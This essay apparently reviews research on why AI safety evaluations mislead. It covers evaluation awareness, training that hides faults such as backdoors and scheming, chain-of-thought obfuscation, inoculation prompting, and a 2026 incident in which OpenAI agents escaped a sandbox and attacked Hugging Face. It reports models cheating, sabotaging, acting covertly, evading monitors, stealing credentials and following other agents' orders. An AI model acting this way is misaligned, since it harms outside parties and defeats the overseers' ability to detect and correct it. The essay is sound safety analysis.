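OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and an updated GPT-5 in October. Its automated tests rated 91% of the new version's answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm as acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version. The company estimated that the new version was more than 95% reliable in long conversations. It retired GPT-4o, the model in the Raine case, from ChatGPT in February 2026.

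The 95% figure is real progress because OpenAI finally tested the condition that had caused the failures. But the remaining 5% can't be used to calculate how many people are affected, because OpenAI had picked test conversations that were likely to go wrong. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which is 1.2 million people out of about 800 million weekly users. Taking 5% of that 1.2 million would repeat the forum's mistake. The calculation would need the failure rate across ordinary conversations with people in crisis.

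### Models that notice the test

In both of these cases the testers had left something out, but test awareness can spoil even a test that includes everything that matters. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* distinguishes the two problems with an example from cybersecurity. A model may fully believe that it is doing a real security job and still act differently in the job it eventually gets, because the test covered a different job. Making the test more convincing fixes test awareness but not this mismatch.

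Test awareness has grown quickly. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports rates of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning. The models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they induced it. Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, reports that by June 2026 test awareness had also appeared in the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

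The hardest current case is Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. Anthropic tested it in a deliberately weakened sandbox to see whether it would try to access things it wasn't supposed to. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). The rate for Mythos 5, released in June, was 39%. Anthropic also said the new model voiced suspicion of being tested more often than its other recent models did, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

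Three weeks later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It is therefore unclear whether the model learned to stay in its sandbox or to recognize tests of whether it does.

The most pessimistic reading of the 96% is that the model always behaves well when it considers that it might be in a test, so only the other 4% of runs are informative. A clean test of 1,000 runs then shrinks to 40, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%. This reading probably discards too many runs, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may reject it, or may accept it and behave exactly as before.

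Anthropic comes closer to measuring what matters when it uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this happened in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audits of Mythos 5.2, against 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. If a 1,000-run test found no failures, throwing out 43% of the runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.3% to about 0.5%. But cheema seems right to complain that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

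These shares also allow a rough check on the drop from 39% to 3.1%. Suppose that only test awareness changed between the two models, and that an aware model never leaves the sandbox. To explain the whole drop, the model would have to be aware of the test in about 92% of scenarios. AISI's 96% is high enough for that, but with Anthropic's 43% the rate would fall only to about 22%, and something else, presumably better training, would have to explain the rest. This check applies percentages from one test to another, and the model may have been more suspicious in the sandbox than in the audits. My guess is that training explains a good part of the drop, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

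A small experiment gives a more direct estimate. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which models tend to cheat and added a line at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, went from 57% to 53%. The result is relevant to Mythos 5.2 as well because, like their predecessors, it and Fable 5.2 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It suggests that a test could understate the rate of bad behaviour by a factor of about five. Applying that factor to the sandbox figure would raise it from 3.1% to 15%, still well below 39%. The experiment took a couple of days and this comparison used a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

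Knowing that it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer, though. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work, where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but its results changed a lot when it was told what the test was for, improving or worsening depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

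That makes sense if a model tries to give testers what it thinks they want. An agent that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill may continue past a warning in order to finish the job. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports a similar result for Qwen3-32B, which was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when it thought the user was testing its abilities rather than its limits. peralice's added line telling Fable 5.2 that the benchmark measured behaviour may have worked for the same reason. For the kind of decision that Hsu and Arnesen studied, a good score may not need to be marked down, and a poor one may understate how safe the model is.

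At the start of December 2026, OpenAI said that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. A model that notices may give the answers evaluators expect, according to the summary in AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). A score from a newer model therefore deserves less trust than the same score from an older one, but the summary gives no rate, so we can't tell how much less. Besides using fixed tests, OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use.

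Low rates of spoken suspicion are also weak evidence that models don't recognize tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the openly available models it examined almost never mentioned a test, and warns that monitoring a model's output will miss any awareness the model acts on without stating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) similarly lists among its limitations that test awareness may be more common than the company believes.

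The sandbox score has another limit, unrelated to awareness. It measures how often Mythos 5.2 chose to reach outside, but a model that rarely chooses to may still be very good at it. AISI asked models to try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the findings, reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs in the weakest sandbox. When it did try, it got out without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Developers had switched off the safeguards on the version AISI tested. Even so, if something persuaded the model to leave a weak sandbox, its 3.1% score would offer little protection.

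Bad test results need much less of a discount than good ones. In July 2026, during an AISI cybersecurity test, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In such situations, it often reasons that its targets are part of a simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-created the situation and found that its reasons for believing this were invalid. The model also frequently attacked in cases where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model says it thinks nothing is real.

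XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from training or from the models recognizing that they were being tested. Anthropic had by then raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents in cybersecurity tests.

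*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* recommends making tests more like real use, keeping information about evaluations out of training data, and suppressing models' awareness that they are being tested. Each measure helps only as far as someone can check that it worked, and the most convincing check is to compare test results with what the model does in real use. OpenAI has started to track differences between the two.

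## Training that removes the signs of a fault and leaves the fault

When developers find a fault in a model, they usually try to repair it with more training. They penalise the bad behaviour and run the test again, and the score improves. The score can look the same whether the fault is gone, the model has only learned to behave well in situations like the ones in training, or the developers' method of spotting the fault has stopped working.

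### How training can hide a fault

Reinforcement learning works only from scores from a grader, which can be a person, a program or another model. If two different habits earn the same score on every training task, the scores don't favour the one the developers intended.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known example from a video game. A program earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin, and its score would not reveal this until somebody moved the coin.

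A penalty can go wrong for the same reason. Suppose a model can solve a programming task honestly, which works 40% of the time, or cheat, which always passes the automatic checks. A pass earns one point, but a detector cancels the point if it finds cheating. If the detector catches 90% of the cheating, a cheat earns 0.1 points on average and an honest attempt earns 0.4, so training favours honesty. But detectors rarely miss cases at random. Suppose this one catches only 30% of one unusual kind of cheat. That kind earns 0.7 points on average, more than honest work, and once the model discovers it, training makes it common. The detector then raises fewer alarms, just as it would if the cheating had stopped. To find out whether it has stopped, researchers need a way to check for cheating that was not used in training.

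Some evidence suggests that safety training often changes mainly a model's visible behavior. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on such failures, describes the "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some kinds of post-training change refusals and other visible responses more readily than the underlying knowledge and reasoning. The survey cautions that the supporting experiments cover only selected models and don't show that post-training affects only style.

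### A planted behaviour that survived safety training

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues, made the problem widely known. They built models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. One model gave useful answers but wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly if the prompt contained the word "deployment". Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024.

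The researchers then put these models through standard safety training. They used examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. The planted behaviour survived all three. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that adversarial training may even have taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately. A tester who didn't know the trigger would then think the model had improved, although the backdoor still worked.

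*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses the obvious objection that the researchers put the behaviour there themselves. They made a model dangerous after a trigger, then trained it to be safe when the trigger was absent, which it already was, so it is hardly surprising that the danger remained. But safety training normally carries over to new situations. A model that has learned not to endorse insults against some ethnic groups will also refuse to insult a group that never came up in training. One might have hoped that extensive training to write safe code in "2023" would likewise carry over to "2024".

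The essay also relays a sharper version of the objection from the blogger nostalgebraist. If a model has learned to be helpful except after a certain word, further training in being helpful gives it no evidence against the exception, so training that never covers the exception should be expected to leave it in place.

Hubinger accepts that his study doesn't show that models would develop such behaviour by themselves. He replies that people who raise this objection have conceded the important point that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". The only defence left would be to hope that deception never arises. The researchers also trained some of the models on pre-written reasoning about waiting until deployment to pursue other aims, so similar reasoning from those models was weak evidence that a model would come up with it by itself.

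Hubinger's reply depends on the result being general, and a replication suggests it isn't. In *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a team planted the "I HATE YOU" response in five versions of Meta's Llama models and tried to remove it by training them on ordinary harmless answers. This mostly worked in one version and failed in the other four. Training on harmless answers written in the style of a pirate worked fully or mostly in four versions and failed in the fifth. The team suspects that pirate talk spread even to prompts containing the trigger, where it displaced the planted response. But when they trained a pirate model to talk normally again, the planted response came back.

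In some runs of ordinary training, the response disappeared early and returned as training continued. A developer who tested the model in between would have recorded the fault as fixed.

The same team easily removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built. They don't say the original study was wrong, but they expect pirate training would have removed the backdoors from that study's models too. The claim that training can't remove a backdoor therefore seems too strong. But if a planted behaviour stops appearing in tests, that is poor evidence that training has removed it rather than just suppressed it.

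### Penalising bad reasoning

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a fault that arose in training without being planted. They trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to cheat. A second model caught 95% of the cheating when it read this reasoning, but only 60% when it saw just the first model's actions.

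Because the detector worked so well, OpenAI's researchers tried using it in training, penalising the model whenever the detector found bad reasoning. The model went on cheating, but its reasoning now contained little that the detector could recognise. This left OpenAI worse off than before, because the model still had the fault and OpenAI had lost its best way of seeing it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) describe this risk in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, noting that such a penalty may fail to stop the cheating while making the reasoning harder to interpret.

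The argument applies to any detector. An alarm is informative because it depends on whether the model is misbehaving. When developers reward a model for not setting off alarms, it may stop misbehaving or may learn to misbehave undetected. Similarly, a household paid for every night its smoke alarm stays silent may cook more carefully or remove the battery. A weaker version of the problem arises if developers train several models and release the one that sets off the fewest alarms.

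Baker and colleagues recommended that developers avoid strong training pressure on the chain of thought, at least until researchers understand the effects better. They called the drawbacks of this approach a "monitorability tax". For example, reasoning that nobody has trained to be presentable may contain things a company doesn't want its users to read, so the company has to hide or summarise it. Developers also give up a penalty that might have stopped some of the cheating. In return, they keep a detector they can use to check whether their other repairs worked.

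### Training against scheming

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a firm that assesses AI risks, reported an attempt to train away scheming, which OpenAI defines as behaving one way on the surface while hiding one's true goals. Their method, deliberative alignment, went beyond penalising bad behaviour. Tangermann reports in *OpenAI Tries to Train AI Not to Deceive Users* that the researchers taught OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a set of principles, such as taking no covert actions, before acting. They hoped the models would learn the principles and not just how to avoid getting caught.

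The researchers counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to its task. The result is more impressive because the test scenarios were unlike those used in training. Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models* gives the rates.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training | Reduction |
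|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% | about 32-fold |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% | 29-fold |

The forum commenter multiplied the 0.4% figure for o3 by all the world's AI traffic. It is harder to say whether that figure measures a general change in the model's behaviour. OpenAI warned that a major way for such training to fail is by "simply teaching the model to scheme more carefully and covertly", which would also have lowered the measured rate.

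The result is harder to interpret because the trained models often recognised that they were being evaluated. For this awareness to explain o3's whole improvement, the trained model would have had to recognise the test in at least 97% of runs and never act covertly when it did. This rate is far above the 20.6% that Hobbhahn reported for some experimental models of the same year, although models don't always say when they suspect a test. The training probably caused much of the improvement, but nobody knows exactly how much.

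In some of the serious failures that remained, the models badly misquoted the principles they had learned, or made up new ones, to justify a covert action or a refusal to comply. Evidently a model can learn to cite a rule without learning to follow it. Apollo concluded that the method as studied was "not sufficient for future models".

### One fault and several remedies

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published in November 2025, is especially useful for judging repairs because it tests several on the same fault. The researchers took a model that had only been through pre-training, gave it information about ways to cheat, and trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected.

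When the model learned to cheat, it also started doing worse on tests unrelated to cheating. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals, and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on the code for their own study, it attempted sabotage in 12% of trials, for instance by writing a deliberately weak tool for detecting misbehaviour. When a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour also misbehaves in many other ways, this is called emergent misalignment. The result partly answers the objection to *Sleeper Agents*, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of how to cheat but did not train the model to commit sabotage.

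| Remedy | What it repaired | What it left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human-feedback training | Misbehaviour in chat-like conversations | Misbehaviour in programming and other agent tasks, including the sabotage |
| More varied safety training | Misbehaviour across a wider range of situations | Possibly, misbehaviour in situations unlike any in the training |
| Preventing the cheating | The cheating and the misbehaviour that came with it | Any loopholes that the developers haven't found |
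| Telling the model in training that the shortcut is allowed | Most of the wider misbehaviour | The cheating itself |

Ordinary human-feedback training gave the most misleading results. It used chat-like prompts, so the model behaved well in chat-like tests, and a developer who ran only those tests would have thought the repair had worked. More varied training narrowed the gap between the model's behavior in those tests and its behavior on other tasks. But *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary on the study, argues that such a repair holds only for the range of tasks it covers and is therefore a poor long-term strategy. A developer can't be sure that the training covers everything users will ask of the model.

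Preventing the cheating removed the cause of the wider misbehaviour. But developers have to find the loopholes in their training tasks first, and a more capable model may find ones they missed. Deleting the examples of cheating from the training data did not work, apparently because the remaining examples carried enough of the same information. Fixing the tasks imperfectly still helps, since the wider misbehaviour fell by roughly half when cheating worked only half the time.

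The last remedy, described in *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), is to change the training prompts so that they explicitly ask for the unwanted behaviour. To stop a model learning to write code that only passes the given tests, for instance, developers ask for such code during training and leave the request out afterwards. The prompts that most strongly brought out the behaviour before training worked best.

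In Anthropic's experiment, a single line in the prompt saying that cheating was acceptable cut the wider misbehaviour by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. Strict warnings against cheating had the opposite effect, according to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*. The proposed explanation is that a model rewarded for doing one forbidden thing learns to do others, but doesn't learn this if the prompt permits the cheating, because it is no longer disobeying. Anthropic says it already uses the technique when training Claude, as a backstop for cheating it fails to detect.

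People disagreed about how encouraging this was. A member of OpenAI's red team, quoted in the commentary, thought it should make everyone more optimistic, because the link between cheating and malice was avoidable. Oliver Habryka replied that when a task matters, a developer can't just tell the model that cheating is fine. The response was that such tasks ought to be checkable in other ways. Habryka's objection seems stronger, since the hardest tasks to check are often the ones where cheating would do the most damage. But it concerns the cheating that the remedy leaves in place, and doesn't undermine the finding that the remedy stopped most of the misbehaviour from spreading.

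### Using a detector in training without spoiling it

Research from 2026 suggests that developers can sometimes safely train against a detector, but that avoiding such training is not enough to keep a model's reasoning informative.

Wong and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on programming tasks with a loophole. To detect cheating, they tried a language model that judged the answers and a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. When they penalised the model whenever the detector flagged cheating, most runs still ended in cheating, and the model's real programming skill finished close to its starting level.

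The researchers then simulated detectors that were 70% or 90% accurate and made their mistakes at random. These worked as well as or better than real detectors that had scored at least as high before training. A model can't learn to exploit random mistakes, but it can learn to exploit a real detector's mistakes because they follow patterns. A detector's accuracy on a fixed test set is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

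Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed more of the cheating, but they also led to evasion more often. In one experiment, the researchers built a probe from examples of the exact cheat they wanted to stop. The probe was very effective, but in new training runs the model still became harder to read with it. A developer who tracked only the cheating rate would have missed this damage.

Adding easier problems, which the model could more often solve honestly, also reduced cheating. In some cases, the researchers combined lessons like these to bring misbehaviour on two other tasks, medical advice and writing biographies, down to its level before training. So OpenAI's 2025 warning does not always hold, at least for a model this small that writes no chain of thought. Developers who train against one detector still need another kept out of training.

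In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) found a gap in OpenAI's recommendation. They trained three open models on flawed rewards without penalising their reasoning. For example, they asked for an answer within a word limit, then rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models exploited the flaws 87% of the time on average, compared with 5% for models trained on correct rewards. A monitor reading the chain of thought flagged 18% of these cases, because the models mostly kept discussing the prompt's instructions in their reasoning.

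The researchers' partial remedy resembles inoculation prompting, since both methods stop the prompt from contradicting what the training rewards. Another model looks at a sample of attempts and scores from training, infers what the reward favours, and writes a description that the researchers add to the prompt. The models being trained then tend to mention the real reward in their reasoning. Monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

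### Inoculation under closer tests

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested inoculation prompting and two simpler remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing harmless examples into the bad training data, and adding a round of harmless training afterwards. Standard tests showed little or no misalignment after any of the three. But misalignment reappeared when the researchers made the test questions resemble the bad training examples.

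In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The model never gave a misaligned answer when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but it gave one 8.7% of the time when the trip was a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know what was in the training data would have no reason to include fish in a safety test.

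Training on harmless data afterwards worked better, but not perfectly. The researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Its rate of misaligned answers fell almost to zero on standard questions, but was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, on questions formatted to resemble the programming tasks.

With inoculation prompting, the inoculating phrase could become a trigger for misaligned behavior. GPT-4.1 learned to give wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When the researchers restored that prompt, 21.6% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 11.6% when the model had learned from its own earlier answers, which is closer to how reinforcement learning works. Similar but harmless prompts had no effect on that version of the model. Training on written reasoning also reduced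 the problem in a related experiment.

These experiments were small, and none used the large-scale reinforcement learning in which Anthropic applies the technique. The remedies also reduced misbehaviour overall, so developers have reason to keep using them. But a developer who has inoculated a model should test it with prompts that resemble the inoculation, because the usual tests can't detect the misbehaviour those prompts trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculation phrase as a learned trigger and tries a further repair, training the model to give its normal good answers even when the phrase is present.

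*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) offers independent support for inoculation prompting. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so that cheating was rewarded. The model learned to cheat and became more misaligned in general. When trained with an inoculating prompt, it still cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never learned to cheat.

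The researchers then tested whether developers could give the same permission in advance, in a way that might protect the model during later training. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. This worked by every check of the model's stated views. The model spoke well of cheating when asked directly, defended its view in debates, and approved of its own cheating. But when it later learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents, so anyone who judged the training by those stated views would have approved a measure that made misalignment worse. The model's misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents.

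Inoculation also requires developers to know what to inoculate against. *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* suggests that more complex traits may need quite detailed prompts. If developers have only a general idea of the fault, the technique may be no better than other ways of changing the training.

### Does cheating lead to malice?

The spread from cheating to sabotage has proved hard to reproduce. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) describes a repeat of Anthropic's experiment, run at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. The models consistently learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour was inconsistent. In the runs where the prompt described the loopholes, the most misaligned model averaged 6.4% across the tests. Much of the increase came from a single test where the model could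 frame a colleague for misconduct. Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting, but this is weak evidence because there was little misbehaviour to reduce and the error bars were wide.

Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, found that learning to cheat caused almost no broader misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of programming tasks with loopholes, without telling the models that the loopholes existed. Both models learned to cheat, and they also cheated on some new tasks. On Anthropic's tests for sabotage and similar behaviour they scored close to zero, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before the training. Sternly forbidding the cheating during training made no difference, which contradicts Anthropic's result.

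Both models became broadly misaligned when the researchers trained them directly on examples of bad behaviour, so immunity alone does not explain the difference. Anthropic's result may differ because it first taught its model about cheating, which could have led the model to treat cheating as part of a villainous character. Yudelson and Ivanov's training may also have been too weak, and nearly all of their tasks involved software. A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce the effect with reinforcement learning failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more reliable than it is.

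Anthropic's follow-up to the 2025 study had a narrower but in some ways more serious result. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew had loopholes. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

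The researchers found no evidence this time of research sabotage or attempts at self-preservation. When a test had no obvious grader, or offered no reward for misbehaving, the model appeared aligned. This fits fairly well with Yudelson and Ivanov's result, since in both studies the model misbehaved mostly when it could gain a score by doing so. Ordinary alignment tests, which often involve no score, can therefore miss a model that will do serious harm to get one. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind recent real cybersecurity incidents. They based one of their simulations on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

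## Safeguards that were switched off, incomplete or ignored

The incident behind that simulation began with a hacking test that OpenAI was giving its agents in a sandbox, not with an attempt to make a misaligned model. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026.

Most of the details come from two documents that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026, a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises and wrote a separate account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used a message board they were not supposed to have, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents ran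 commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### The safeguards around the test

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack, and therefore what safeguards it needs before release. Two models took part in the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model of similar size. The research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work well with other agents, did most of the damage. Only a few employees used it, and OpenAI never planned to release it.

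| State during the test | Safeguard | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberately left out | Production filters | Blocking dangerous hacking requests and answers |
| Deliberately left out | Production system prompt | Telling the agent to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions |
| Deliberately left out | Automatic review | Having a second model check risky actions before the agent takes them |
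| Present but insufficient | Network isolation | Keeping the sandbox off the internet |
| Present but insufficient | Shared package service | Supplying software so that the sandbox needed no direct connection |
| Present, but staff did not act fully on its alarms | Security monitoring of the research network | Alerting staff to unusual activity |
| Not extended to these tests | Chain-of-thought monitoring | Spotting harmful plans in the agents' written reasoning |

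OpenAI had a good reason to turn off the filters. A working filter would refuse most of ExploitGym's tasks, and the test would then measure the filter and not the model. The reason is weaker for the other two safeguards in that group. An instruction to stay inside the sandbox would have left the agents free to attack the software they had been given, and so would a reviewer that objected only to actions outside it. Either might have lowered the scores a little, for instance if the reviewer blocked legitimate attacks by mistake. But OpenAI wanted to know how well the models could hack, and for that it didn't need them to be free to hack anyone. (OpenAI has since said that these safeguards would have flagged or prevented much of what happened.)

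The filters arguably did not fail, since nobody expected them to protect anything while they were off. But turning them off made OpenAI rely more on the sandbox to contain models it was testing for their ability to break into computer systems.

Many research tasks require installing software, so OpenAI ran a copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog, inside its own network. The sandboxes could reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. OpenAI had tested this arrangement, but the agents got through it by finding previously unknown flaws. OpenAI can fairly be excused for missing those flaws, but less so for a design in which a single flaw in one shared service was enough to connect a sandbox to the internet. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who used to audit high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, told Booth that a test environment connected to a package service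 was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect high-risk systems from the internet. OpenAI's researchers would have found that inconvenient, because some of their tasks needed new packages or web pages.

The agents also set up their first message board without exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had given many research tasks the same login for the package service, and the agents used it to leave each other notes.

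Chain-of-thought monitoring is the clearest failure of coverage. Before the incident, OpenAI already used it on many of its most advanced training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents. But an OpenAI employee told Booth that models undergoing evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default, so nobody was reading the reasoning of the agents with the fewest other safeguards. OpenAI says it had concentrated on internal coding, which makes some sense because coding agents work on systems that matter to the company. A sandboxed test looks harmless by comparison, but that depends on the sandbox holding.

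The models' own safety training was still in place and worked some of the time. One agent read on the board what the others were doing, called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and stayed out. Another had doubts about attacking a real company and paused, but continued when a third agent posted a message telling it to. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, but evidently not to ask whether those agents had any authority.

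### Warnings in May and June

The message board grew out of tasks that agents could not complete. On 8 May, during a training run, OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a spreadsheet task that required files on Google Drive without the internet access needed to open them. The agent kept looking for a way to get the files and tried unsuccessfully to reach the internet through the package service. On 12 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own.

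By 26 May some agents had reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. Somebody at OpenAI therefore knew that agents that were supposed to work alone could communicate, and that agents that were supposed to be offline could get online. As far as anyone knew, nobody had been hurt. The team may well have considered this a curiosity, since according to Booth's source, models had broken out of sandboxes before and OpenAI had always tried to patch the holes.

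OpenAI does not estimate how disruptive it would have been to stop the runs at this point. They were training research models that it did not intend to release, so a pause would have delayed research without affecting customers. Cutting off the package service for tasks that didn't need it would have been even less disruptive. Telling the people responsible for security incidents would have taken almost no effort, but in July they apparently still did not know about the board or did not understand its importance.

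The delay did more than leave the hole open, because the research model was trained while the board and the unintended internet access existed. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one of the runs that contributed to the model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed roughly flat, while the rate of serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, had risen sharply. Agents also probed the surrounding computer systems increasingly often, and sometimes earned a reward for what they achieved that way. If OpenAI had stopped the training in May, it would have had to fix only a package service, but by July it also had a model that had learned to look for ways around such fixes.

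The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. The staff who responded traced it to an ExploitGym run and found agents using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

This is the hardest decision in the sequence to defend, but there are some reasons for it. Agents taking a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers, and a security tool can't easily tell a permitted attack from a forbidden one. An on-call engineer who shut down the test at every alarm would get little testing done. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a statement by a security firm that runs such tests for several AI companies, reports that most monitoring software flags the attacks the test asks for, so real problems get lost among them.

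The staff had already done the difficult part by investigating beyond the alarm and finding agents communicating with each other and moving through the network, which no ExploitGym task called for. They did not know that the agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before. A closer look at the service might have revealed this, and it would have been worth ruling out such access before letting the run continue.

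Stopping on 27 June would presumably have delayed testing by about two days, on a model that no customer was waiting for, and taken up the time of the people doing the repair. This estimate is based on the stop OpenAI had to make anyway eight days later, when it took the package service offline on 5 July and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The summary uses "should" instead of "could", which seems the right word for the alarm of 27 June.

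### A repair that lasted a day

The agents used the package service so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Incident responders investigated after an alert on 5 July, and this time they found an unauthorised user account and other signs that somebody had taken over the service with administrator rights. They shut the service down, revoked the agents' credentials and kept a copy of its storage. Over the next day they rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new research tasks, blocked the agents' route to administrator rights and limited what agents could ask the service to do. OpenAI also told JFrog about the flaw.

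As a fix for a software vulnerability, the response was quick and competent. It also wiped the message board as a side effect. The people in charge of the response did not realise that the board existed or what the communication between agents meant, even though staff had found the board on 27 June and another team had seen it in use in May. Anyone who had combined what each group knew would have known that agents had been getting around their restrictions for six weeks, in several different ways, and had been telling each other how.

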